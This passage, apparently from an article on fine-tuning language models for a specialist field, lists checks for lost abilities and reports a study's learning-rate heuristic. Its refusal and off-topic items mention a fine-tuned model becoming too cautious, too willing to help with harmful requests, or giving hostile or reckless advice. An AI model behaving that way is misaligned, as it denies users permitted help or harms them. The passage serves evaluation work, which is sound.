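- **Known facts.** Ask about 200 facts in the field that the original model gets right, and count how many it now gets wrong.
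- **General skills.** Include tests with written answers, especially on following instructions.
- **Refusals.** Use harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, since a model can become too willing or too cautious.
- **Unrelated conversation.** Ask open questions outside the field and read the answers for hostile or reckless advice.

The general tests needn't be extensive. On each task they tried, Joshi and colleagues found that three tests (general knowledge, mathematics and refusals) led to the same choice of settings as the full set of nine.

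If other skills have declined, the firm should change the learning rate before asking experts for more examples. Joshi and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and a medium learning rate, then trying a lower rate if scores on other skills have fallen by more than 2 points and a higher rate otherwise. This took four training runs per task instead of 21. It found the best settings on two of the three tasks. On the third, the bar exam, its combined score for gains and losses was 2.7 points below the best.
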